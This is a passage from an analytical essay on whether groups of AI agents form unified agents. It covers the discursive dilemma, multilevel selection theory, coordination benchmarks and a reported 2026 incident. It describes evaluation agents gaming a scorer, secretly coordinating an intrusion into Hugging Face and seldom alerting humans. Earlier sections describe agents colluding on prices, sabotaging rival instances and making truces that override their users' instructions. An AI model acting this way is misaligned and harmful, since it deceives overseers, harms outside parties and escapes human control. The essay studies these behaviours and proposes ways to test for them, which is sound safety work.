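| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each instance's views are consistent, the majority views contradict one another. Most instances accept that the payment code is safe, most accept that the database is safe, and most deny that both are. Pettit named this problem the *discursive dilemma*. A group that adopted all three majority views could assure one customer that each part was safe and tell another that it had cancelled the release because one of them wasn't. Nobody could reliably predict the group's actions from its beliefs.

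The problem is fairly common. If three members judged p and q by tossing coins, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. The figure approaches 25% as the group grows.

The group can restore consistency by voting only on p and q and working out the rest from those results. It will then release the program, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. It could instead follow the majority against the release, but then it has to give up p or q, even though a majority accepts each of them. Or it could let one instance decide everything, but then the group's views are just that instance's views.

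A cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers while also meeting these three conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' views on that question.

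To stay consistent whatever its members think, a group must therefore either treat them unequally or sometimes reject the majority's view on a question to fit the group's answers to other questions.

The group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. If we add a third requirement, that the backup works (r), and each instance doubts a different one of the three, then each requirement passes by two votes to one. If the group votes on the requirements and works out the conclusion from them, it releases the program, although every instance would have refused. So we can't treat the group's decision as shorthand for what its members think about releasing the program. A defender of the shorthand view could still explain the decision from the individual votes and the rule that combines them. But this explanation gets longer with every decision, and at some point it becomes easier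 to predict the group from its own recorded beliefs.

In practice, a group might accept p in March and q in April, then discover in May that most of its members oppose the conclusion. To stay consistent, it must either follow its record over the current majority or change the record. People find this hard because they forget earlier decisions or resent being bound by them. AI instances could do this with a shared file of decisions and an instruction to follow the file. A simple group agent may therefore be easier to build from AI instances than from people.

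But consistency alone is weak evidence of such an agent. The dilemma cannot arise if all three instances vote the same way, as copies of one model often would. A consistent record is stronger evidence if the members disagreed in some of the votes.

### Competition inside the group

Biologists have asked a similar question about ant colonies and other animal groups. Natural selection makes individual organisms look as though they are trying to maximise their reproductive success. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when it does the same for groups. They described a group as an agent that chooses its features to maximise its expected reproductive success, then checked when this description matches what happens to genes.

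They relied on an equation by George Price, which splits the effect of selection on a trait into two parts:

change in the trait's average = cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + average over groups of cov(*wᵢⱼ*, *pᵢⱼ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the average value of the trait in group *i*, and *wᵢ* is the average number of surviving offspring per member, scaled so that its average across the whole population is 1. The same letters with the subscript *ij* refer to member *j* of group *i*. The covariance, cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The first term of the sum is selection between groups, and the second is selection within them.

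For example, suppose a population consists of two groups of four. Three members share food in the first group and one does in the second, so half the population shares. Members of the first group leave 1.2 offspring on average, and members of the second leave 0.8. But within each group, those who keep their food leave 0.4 more offspring than those who share. Selection between groups raises the proportion of sharers by 5 percentage points, and selection within groups lowers it by 7.5. The proportion therefore falls from 50% to 47.5%, even though sharing is good for the group. If members hadn't competed with each other, it would have risen to 55%.

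Gardner and Grafen set out six links that should hold if selection treats groups as maximising agents. One is that selection changes nothing once every group is doing as well as possible. All six hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. Four hold if the members differ but something stops them from competing. If members compete freely, none holds in general. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* similarly concludes that groups will appear designed to maximise their success only if something almost eliminates selection within them.

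Exactly when a group qualifies as an agent is open to argument. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines the six links and distinguishes two ways of understanding them, which have different implications for this question.

The original model also left out the most familiar case, an insect colony in which only the queen reproduces. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to such colonies. Workers may differ genetically, but none can leave more offspring than another because none reproduces. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes play a part, however, one of the links may be trivial unless the workers are related to the queen. If they were unrelated, a colony could succeed because of its workers' genes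 without passing those genes on.

### What would count as competition among AI instances

Instances of a model don't have offspring, but training and operators' choices determine which of their habits survive into the next version. Instances with the same weights may still have reason to compete, because training reinforces whatever the developer scores. This differs from a group of genetically identical animals, which we might expect to have no reason to compete because their genes spread equally well whichever one reproduces.

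Suppose a developer scores each instance on how many tickets it closes. Training will then favour weights that make an instance grab the easy tickets and leave the hard ones to others, even though the others are its copies. If the developer scores the whole project instead, an instance gains nothing by taking easy work from another. So we should judge how unified a group of copies is likely to become by what its developer rewards as well as by whether its members share weights.

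The comparison with an insect colony also suggests checking for selection within the group. Instances that can influence the future only through the next version of their shared weights are like workers that depend on one queen to pass on their genes. But an operator may also save notes from the instances that closed the most tickets and share those notes with the rest, which creates such selection. A note that recommends claiming easy tickets early could then spread, even if it slowed the project down.

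A group doesn't have to meet the biological condition to be an agent. Gardner and Grafen's result concerns groups shaped by natural selection, but people can design a group to pursue a goal from the start. Many companies have fierce office politics and still act on their business plans, though the rivalry makes them less coherent and sometimes makes them fail. The condition is more useful as a guide to which groups are likely to become more unified with further training.

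### Measuring how far a group works as a whole

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tries to measure from behaviour alone whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiment, ten agents each picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

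Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents keep halving the remaining range. They might guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and then 14, which gives totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. Now they are stuck, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. They can succeed only if they guess different numbers, such as seven choosing 14 and three choosing 13.

Riedl's measures use *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Imagine tossing two coins and recording whether they match. Either coin alone tells us nothing about the result, but the two together settle it. *Synergy* is information of this kind, which several sources provide together and none provides separately. His simplest test for it in a group of *n* agents is

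S = I(*Vₜ*; *Vₜ₊₁*) − [I(*X*₁,*ₜ*; *Vₜ₊₁*) + … + I(*Xₙ*,*ₜ*; *Vₜ₊₁*)]

where I stands for mutual information, *Vₜ* is the group's error in round *t* (its total minus the target), and *X*₁,*ₜ* to *Xₙ*,*ₜ* are the agents' guesses in that round, each measured from an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when we add up what each one provides.

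This test can miss synergy in groups whose members act alike, because it counts the same information several times. If ten identical agents each provide 0.3 bits about the next error, and the current error also provides 0.3 bits, S is 0.3 − 3 = −2.7. Riedl therefore used two further measures. The first is how much of each pair of agents' next guesses we can predict only by knowing both current guesses. The second is how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error. He compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the data to see what chance would produce.

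He ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and the advice to keep halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, he gave the agents personas and also told them to consider what the others might guess and to complement it. One agent in the third condition reasoned that if somebody else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely."

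Three agents' guesses predicted the next error better than chance only in groups that received the extra instruction. Agents in these groups also differed from each other most consistently, which Riedl interprets as a sign of stable, complementary roles. But three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so he found no sign of more complicated teamwork.

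The evidence for synergy is less clear. The pair measure was statistically significant in 37% of the groups with only the rules, 44% of those with personas, and 18% of those with the extra instruction. Chance would give about 5%. For S, the figure was about 3.5%, so the claim that S was positive rests on tests that pool all the groups. The results also depended on the statistical method. In one analysis of pairs, removing steady trends left synergy in every condition except the one with the extra instruction, while comparing the agents with simulated ones that didn't coordinate left synergy only in the condition with that instruction.

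The extra instruction did not clearly help groups find the target either. Success rates for GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups did better if they combined synergy with agreement among their members, but neither predicted success alone. In later tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% of games with only the rules, 75% with personas and 71% with the extra instruction. The figures for Qwen3 were 51%, 71% and 58%. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about each other's guesses, and Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

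The experiment could not show that a group had a goal of its own, because every agent started with the goal of hitting the target. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, which also occurs in very simple systems. Calculating S requires knowing which quantity the group is trying to control, and overseers would not know this about a group with a hidden goal. The pair measure doesn't require that knowledge, but it can't identify the goal.

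### Four tests of unity

Investigators with access to the agents and their messages, as in the Hugging Face attack, could look for four signs that a group is one agent:

1. Its members act consistently with each other. Investigators could ask several members separately about the group's plans, and check whether their answers and actions fit together. Agreement means more if the members have different information or instructions.
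2. The group keeps its goal when members are replaced. Investigators could swap members for fresh instances, starting with the one that assigns the work. If the others then abandon the project, the goal probably belonged to that member. If the newcomers read the shared records and continue, it is more reasonable to attribute the goal to the group.
3. The group suppresses conflict among its members. Investigators could offer one member an easy way to improve its own score at the expense of the others, and see whether it refuses or the others stop it. If all the members have the same client and the same score, there may be no conflict to suppress, so the offer has to create one.
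4. The group pursues a goal that no member was given. Investigators could compare what the group does with the instructions of every member, and then block its usual route. A group that finds another route to the same result probably has that result as a goal, unless the result is only a necessary step in somebody's assigned task.

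## How well AI agents work together now

Riedl's agents could do little more than guess numbers, but in tests that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had their own computers, a shared forum and up to twelve hours to work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a result. They do much worse as peers, when each has its own goals, works for a long time and has no authority over the others.

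In the firm with a hundred instances, one instance might ask another for a list of every function that uses the billing table, and treat the answer like the output of a search. If both have to change the table, they need to agree on who goes first, keep to that order and notice when the other's plans change.

### Finding flaws and building a game

Anthropic first tried a job that divides easily. It told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs, gave them all the same instructions and let them plan on the forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

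With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the independent agents. But the independent agents were told to search the core directories, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group missed nine that the independent agents found.

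The group's advantage therefore came largely from being free to choose where to search. Its members did coordinate modestly, by building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw, but independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more flaws.

An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. To test agents that depend on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, and repeated the test with five Claude models. The games were all bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no person could follow, so Anthropic judged the coordination from the record of changes to the code.

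It used two measures. The first was the proportion of *pull requests* (proposed sets of changes) that ended up in the common version. The second was *code sharing*, which is how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Files count for more if the agent wrote more of them. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and others wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent scores 0 if no one else has worked on any of its files.

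The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but kept making conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, combined a high acceptance rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

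Anthropic also tried assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. A single measure of coordination can mislead. Accepted changes alone would suggest that Opus 4.8 had learned to coordinate, but it had mostly learned to avoid interfering with the other agents.

### Using what other agents know

Working together also requires agents to pool what they know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, and groups of people often fail at it because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

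A majority chose the better option in about 85% of the games with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. If four voters tossed coins, at least three would pick the better option about 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could evidently weigh the evidence. The weaker groups therefore failed because members did not share the decisive facts or did not persuade the others.

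Another test required agents to doubt an unreliable peer. An agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without any warning that a scout might be unreliable. Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Agents need to judge which peer to believe, because telling them to trust their peers less would probably help in this test but hurt in the hidden-profile test.

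Some failures arose because the agents were too similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all began checking it up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Such correlated behaviour can make a group perform worse than its members would alone. A forum where agents can agree on rules might help, though Anthropic notes that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

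### How much each extra agent adds

The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in the multi-agent results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and further agents added much less. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up with more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, describes such diminishing returns with a parameter from economics called "stepping on toes", written λ, which measures how much people get in each other's way. In economists' models of research, *N* workers make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one. A hundred workers are therefore a hundred times as fast as one if λ is 1, and no faster than one if λ is 0.

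Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hundred agents would then work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. If a job took one agent 100 hours, the group would finish in 4 to 10 hours but use 400 to 1,000 hours of combined work. Doubling the number of agents would raise the group's speed by 41% to 62%.

Ord says this range is close to what economists find for human teams. That fits Barnett's expectation that AI systems will not at first coordinate far better than people do. But λ depends on the job as well as the workers. A hundred people can pick apples almost a hundred times as fast as one, but they cannot write a novel a hundred times as fast. A higher λ for a later model would therefore show better coordination only if both models had done the same job.

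The formula also wrongly implies that more agents always help. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that performance tends to level off or even fall once a group passes a certain size, because its members have too much information to handle. The paper adds that the overhead of communicating and synchronising often grows faster than the benefits of working together, which supports Barnett's point that synchronising effort is difficult even for intelligent workers.

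The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly make work faster and add little ability to solve harder problems. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns from adding agents may change. His forecast also extends curves from a hundred agents to a billion, so the pattern would have to hold while the group grew by a factor of ten million.

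### Are teams more capable, or only faster?

A paper that researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley released on 17 September 2026 suggests that teams of AI agents can do more than save time. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and that on one task only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

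Giving a single agent more time may not be a fair comparison, because agents often stop improving. Fan and colleagues propose measuring the *collaboration gain*,

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best that can be achieved without collaboration at the same total cost. The team gains from working together only if Γ is above 1. Otherwise, the same money would have done at least as much without any teamwork.

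Whether Γ exceeds 1 can depend on the choice of Φ_S. In one task of *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), two agents working together for 6 hours scored 57.4 on average, and one agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7, which makes Γ about 1.09. But the better of two agents working separately for 6 hours scored 57.6, which makes Γ slightly less than 1. The pair beat the single agent because it had two attempts, and a second attempt helped more than extending the first. Single agents improved only from 52.0 to 52.7 between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

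At the much larger budget of 120 agent-hours, the best result was 75.5 for teams of two and 71.4 for separate agents. But this budget used all ten team runs, so a single lucky run could explain the lead. When the experimenters instead estimated the best result by fitting normal distributions to the scores, they got 69.8 for teams and 71.6 for separate agents. Teams' scores varied less from run to run, which is usually an advantage but makes an exceptionally good result rarer.

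Other comparisons at equal cost also disagree:

- In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 tried to make software faster. For $300, a team achieved a speed-up of 2.13 times and a single agent 1.65 times. In a second comparison, the two were close after each had spent $200. The single agent did better on the workload it had been optimising, and the team did better on two others that it had not optimised for.
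- *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used simulated household tasks. Searching for better instructions raised the success rate of a single agent by 9.7 percentage points and that of a team by 11.2. The difference amounts to two tasks out of 134, well within the range of chance. Even with two to three times as much computing power, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9%.

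In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better programs than single agents but cost more, and their advantage was largest on easy tasks. The gains on easy tasks more likely come from extra attempts and extra checking than from new abilities. If teamwork mainly gave agents new abilities, we would expect it to help most on the tasks that are hardest for a single agent.

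The second comparison in *Evolving Agent Teams* suggests a more practical advantage, which is that a team can put more money to use before a deadline. The single agent had spent only $200 of its $1,000 budget by the 20-hour deadline. The team had spent that much after about 8 hours, and it kept improving as it went on to spend $509. Whether this counts as speed or ability may not matter to someone with an urgent problem.

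Earlier models did not do well in teams. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With equal computing power, a single agent almost always did at least as well as any of five kinds of team. The Stanford researchers think this is because agents lose information whenever they hand work over, while a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning. A 2025 Berkeley study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified what went wrong in more than 1,600 failed runs of seven multi-agent systems, according to Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*.

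We can't tell how much of the difference between these results and those in the Microsoft and Berkeley paper is due to better coordination, because both the models and the tasks changed. The Stanford tests required a single chain of reasoning, which leaves little work to divide among agents, while the newer paper found the largest gains on long tasks with checkable steps. The collection of failures doesn't help either, because we can't tell from it how often single agents would have failed at the same work.

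### Training agents together

Developers have begun to train AI systems to coordinate, which is one reason to expect them to get better at it. Understanding AI summarises several interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built AI systems that won at poker. In June 2025, he compared AI systems to cavemen because each worked in isolation. Researchers had tried to make agents cooperate, but nothing had worked very well. He thought the field's methods guided the agents too closely.

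OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. It gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this kind of cooperation "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents interrupted their reasoning. He attributed the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and more capable, though he gave few details about what else OpenAI had changed.

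Barnett claims that coordination does not improve automatically with intelligence. Anthropic agrees, because its more capable models were not always better collaborators. Brown gives intelligence a larger role, but he also describes training models specifically for teamwork. If such training is the main cause of better coordination, coordination could improve quickly once a developer starts it, even if the model's other abilities improve gradually.

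Opinions about how much people need to organise the agents have also changed. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) predicted that teams of agents would be a partial exception to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that more computing power tends to beat methods based on human insight. It cited a test in which Opus 4.5 directed other Claude models in a search. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, a post on One Useful Thing, a teacher of managers says he too had thought people would have to design such teams carefully, much as they build companies. He now says that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too.

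The experiments only partly support him. Assigning roles barely helped Anthropic's game builders, but in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, teams did best with heavy guidance. Capable agents may organise themselves well enough to be useful and still benefit from instructions.

The largest group of agents so far was also the hardest to learn from. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down by producing infinite values. Alberto's *A Bad Day For Humans, a Worse Day For Humanity* notes that the company said it used 10,000 agents running on a model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The announcement came amid a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over credit for the work.

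Even if the solution is correct, teamwork may have contributed little to it. Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", and gave most of it to the underlying model. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive, so his estimate is an informed guess. On Ord's figures, 10,000 agents would be three to five times as fast as 1,000, which might be worth paying for if a rival is working on the same problem.

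Brown also doubts that groups of agents will soon make AI research a hundred times faster, though he doesn't rule out a threefold gain. If λ were the only limit, roughly 700 to 10,000 agents would be enough for a hundredfold gain. But AI researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish, and adding agents doesn't shorten a training run.

### Is there a trend?

To measure the rate of improvement, we would need to run the same test under the same conditions on several generations of models. The closest we have is BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic reported scores for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone and in a multi-agent arrangement, and R&D World (2026) lists both scores for two later models. The last column of the table shows the proportion of a single agent's failures that disappeared when several agents worked on the questions.

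| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The scores suggest rapid progress, since all three models came out within about four months in 2026, but they aren't a reliable measure of its rate. A gain of a few points could come from a larger token budget, better search tools or more agents, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether these stayed the same. The multi-agent arrangement may also have used more computing power, which would account for some of its advantage. If one model directed the others, as in the earlier search test with Opus 4.5, the scores measure how well it used them as tools.

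Anthropic's game experiment is better controlled, because the same team gave five models the same job. Sonnet 5 clearly improved on Sonnet 4.6, but progress across the models was not steady, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview raised one measure by sacrificing the other. In the hidden-profile test, Mythos 5 was so far ahead of the other models that the improvement looks sudden rather than gradual. That could be because the test has a threshold, or because Mythos 5 was much better at everything. Ord's estimate of λ covers only one model.

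No measure of coordination has been repeated often enough, under the same conditions, to show how fast groups of AI agents are improving. For single agents, METR can estimate how quickly the length of the tasks they complete is growing. For groups, the evidence shows only that newer models often do better, and that the improvement depends on which part of coordination ability we measure. This is compatible with Barnett's gradual rise, but it doesn't rule out a series of jumps.

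### Skill and willingness

All these tests measure how well agents do joint work that people asked for, but not whether agents would act together against their instructions. A team of agents could be excellent at writing software and still report every suspicious request it received.

Some of Anthropic's other experiments come closer to testing willingness. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same product for 10 and chose a selling price, with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the simplest theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents could communicate privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

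Colluding took far less skill than building a game, because the agents had to agree only on a number. It was also a good way to achieve the goal they had been given, so they were not disobeying anyone when they colluded at the customers' expense. The experiment shows that agents will readily cooperate against outsiders when it serves their instructions. It does not show whether they would cooperate against the people who instruct them.

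In another experiment, three instances of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the instances soon treated one another as saboteurs and began to sabotage one another in return. Agents locked each other out of the computer, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest.

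In many of the truces, the agents did what an overseer would want. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent using the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked them to do.

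This is much milder than a conspiracy, because at least two of the three users were going to be disappointed anyway. Still, the agents made an agreement, kept it without outside enforcement and put it above their original instructions. The models worst at reaching a truce could not have done this, because they never stopped fighting. The ability to reach a truce ended the sabotage, but it also let the agents settle the matter among themselves.

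Training agents to achieve objectives together might increase their willingness to coordinate as well as their skill at it. *Understanding AI* raises a related worry that agents trained to be collaborative could meet strangers' agents online and be talked into working against their own users. A developer could test for changes in both skill and willingness by giving a model two jobs before and after such training: a shared project like the game, and a task where agents could profit by breaking a rule together. If only the score on the shared project rose, the training would have made the agents better at working together without making them more likely to conspire. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were skilled enough to form teams and divide up the work without being told to, so developers have a reason to measure willingness as well as skill.

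## What two large groups of AI agents did in 2026

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could attack software. It tested them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must prove that it can exploit the flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face.

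The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

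Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also powered about 5% of the attackers, while the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators warn that their AI assistants made mistakes, may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated, and could have lied without anyone noticing. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public details from the report. The investigators searched for team structures and large joint projects but had little time to use the results. The message counts are therefore more reliable than any judgement of how sophisticated the teamwork was.

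### A common problem

Most of the agents that used the board had a task that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, which led them to a server that supplied software to all of them. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a note there asking for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

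The agents had different tasks, but they were all trying to pass the automatic scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They believed, however, that the scorer would also check how they got their answers and reject any produced this way. METR thinks they were wrong and that correct answers alone would have been enough. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that probably did not exist. This shared belief is weak evidence that they had become one agent, since nearly all of them had started with the same weights and were reading the same messages.

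### Division of labour

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main organiser. It divided the search for a cheat into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often split up and passed on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could be anywhere from a sixth to almost half.

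The organiser never controlled the board as a chief executive controls a company. Even on the first day, 9 July, it sent only about 20% of all assignments. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5%, because it had become less active and others were organising the attack. METR considers these figures uncertain because they combine counts from two different methods.

The agents shared tools and files, so they developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could claim ownership of a job, tell others to hold off, or announce a plan and give others a chance to veto it. In one team, a file disappeared and its owner did not answer messages. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected.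 The owner later thanked the teammate.

Other customs grew out of particular problems. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent, who found the board too cluttered, seems to have reinvented mailboxes, and others copied the idea. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

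The agents seem to have used the board more to share information and ask questions than to direct each other's work. METR classified roughly 37,400 messages as information or ideas, 19,300 as questions or requests, and 3,800 as coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. The classification is rough, and a request can be an order in practice.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began as one of several projects. The agents hoped to find clues there about the scorer. When one of them made a breakthrough early on 11 July, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. They specialised in different parts of the attack, and new organisers emerged to direct them.

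METR had its AI assistants classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. By their count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. If they are about right, most of the agents joined because the attack looked useful for their own tasks, without needing to be told to.

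### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for what they called the "collective", so self-interest does not explain everything they did. For example, the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had finished. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board once the scorer started. An agent that tried this could disrupt its own scoring and could not benefit, because it would no longer be running.

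Several early attempts raised false alarms. The organiser later told other agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare, and it then sent back part of the information. No agent could have learned this alone, so the episode is a clear case of coordination.

The recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in a test that would probably ruin its own task, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to put the test off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently gave in, though METR could not confirm that it ran the test.

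Many volunteers gave up less than it seems, because they thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they had not earned. Suppose such an agent believes it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up an expected 0.02 passes, and the others would gain an expected 3. The experiment would be worthwhile even if the agent cared only a hundredth as much about another agent's success as about its own. A slight inclination to help is therefore enough to explain many of the sacrifices.

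The agent that had suggested the reporting program to the group also prepared one for itself. Minutes before finishing, it deleted the program because it judged that the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its own task.

### Where the group broke down

The organiser complained that there were "too many duplicate efforts". The rules for avoiding collisions also sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another told everyone to leave its work alone, later found that somebody had overwritten it, and suspected that whoever did so was reckless or malicious.

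Errors could also spread through the group. The agents' computers sometimes crashed and restarted, and several agents announced patterns in the timing after seeing only a few cases. One agent predicted a wave of restarts and persuaded others to rush their experiments to finish before it, but the restarts did not come at the predicted time.

Very few agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. One judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the agent that had asked obeyed, even though it was already using a system that agents had broken into. An agent that recognised the attack as out of bounds gave a more typical response: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents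 that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that tried.

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the scorer. OpenAI states that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did break into Hugging Face, but they did not achieve their purpose for doing so. METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them towards that purpose and how much distracted them from it.

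The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that METR's assistants had identified as the main organisers were gone by early that day. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, but suspect that something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers on 13 July.

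### Where the habit may have come from

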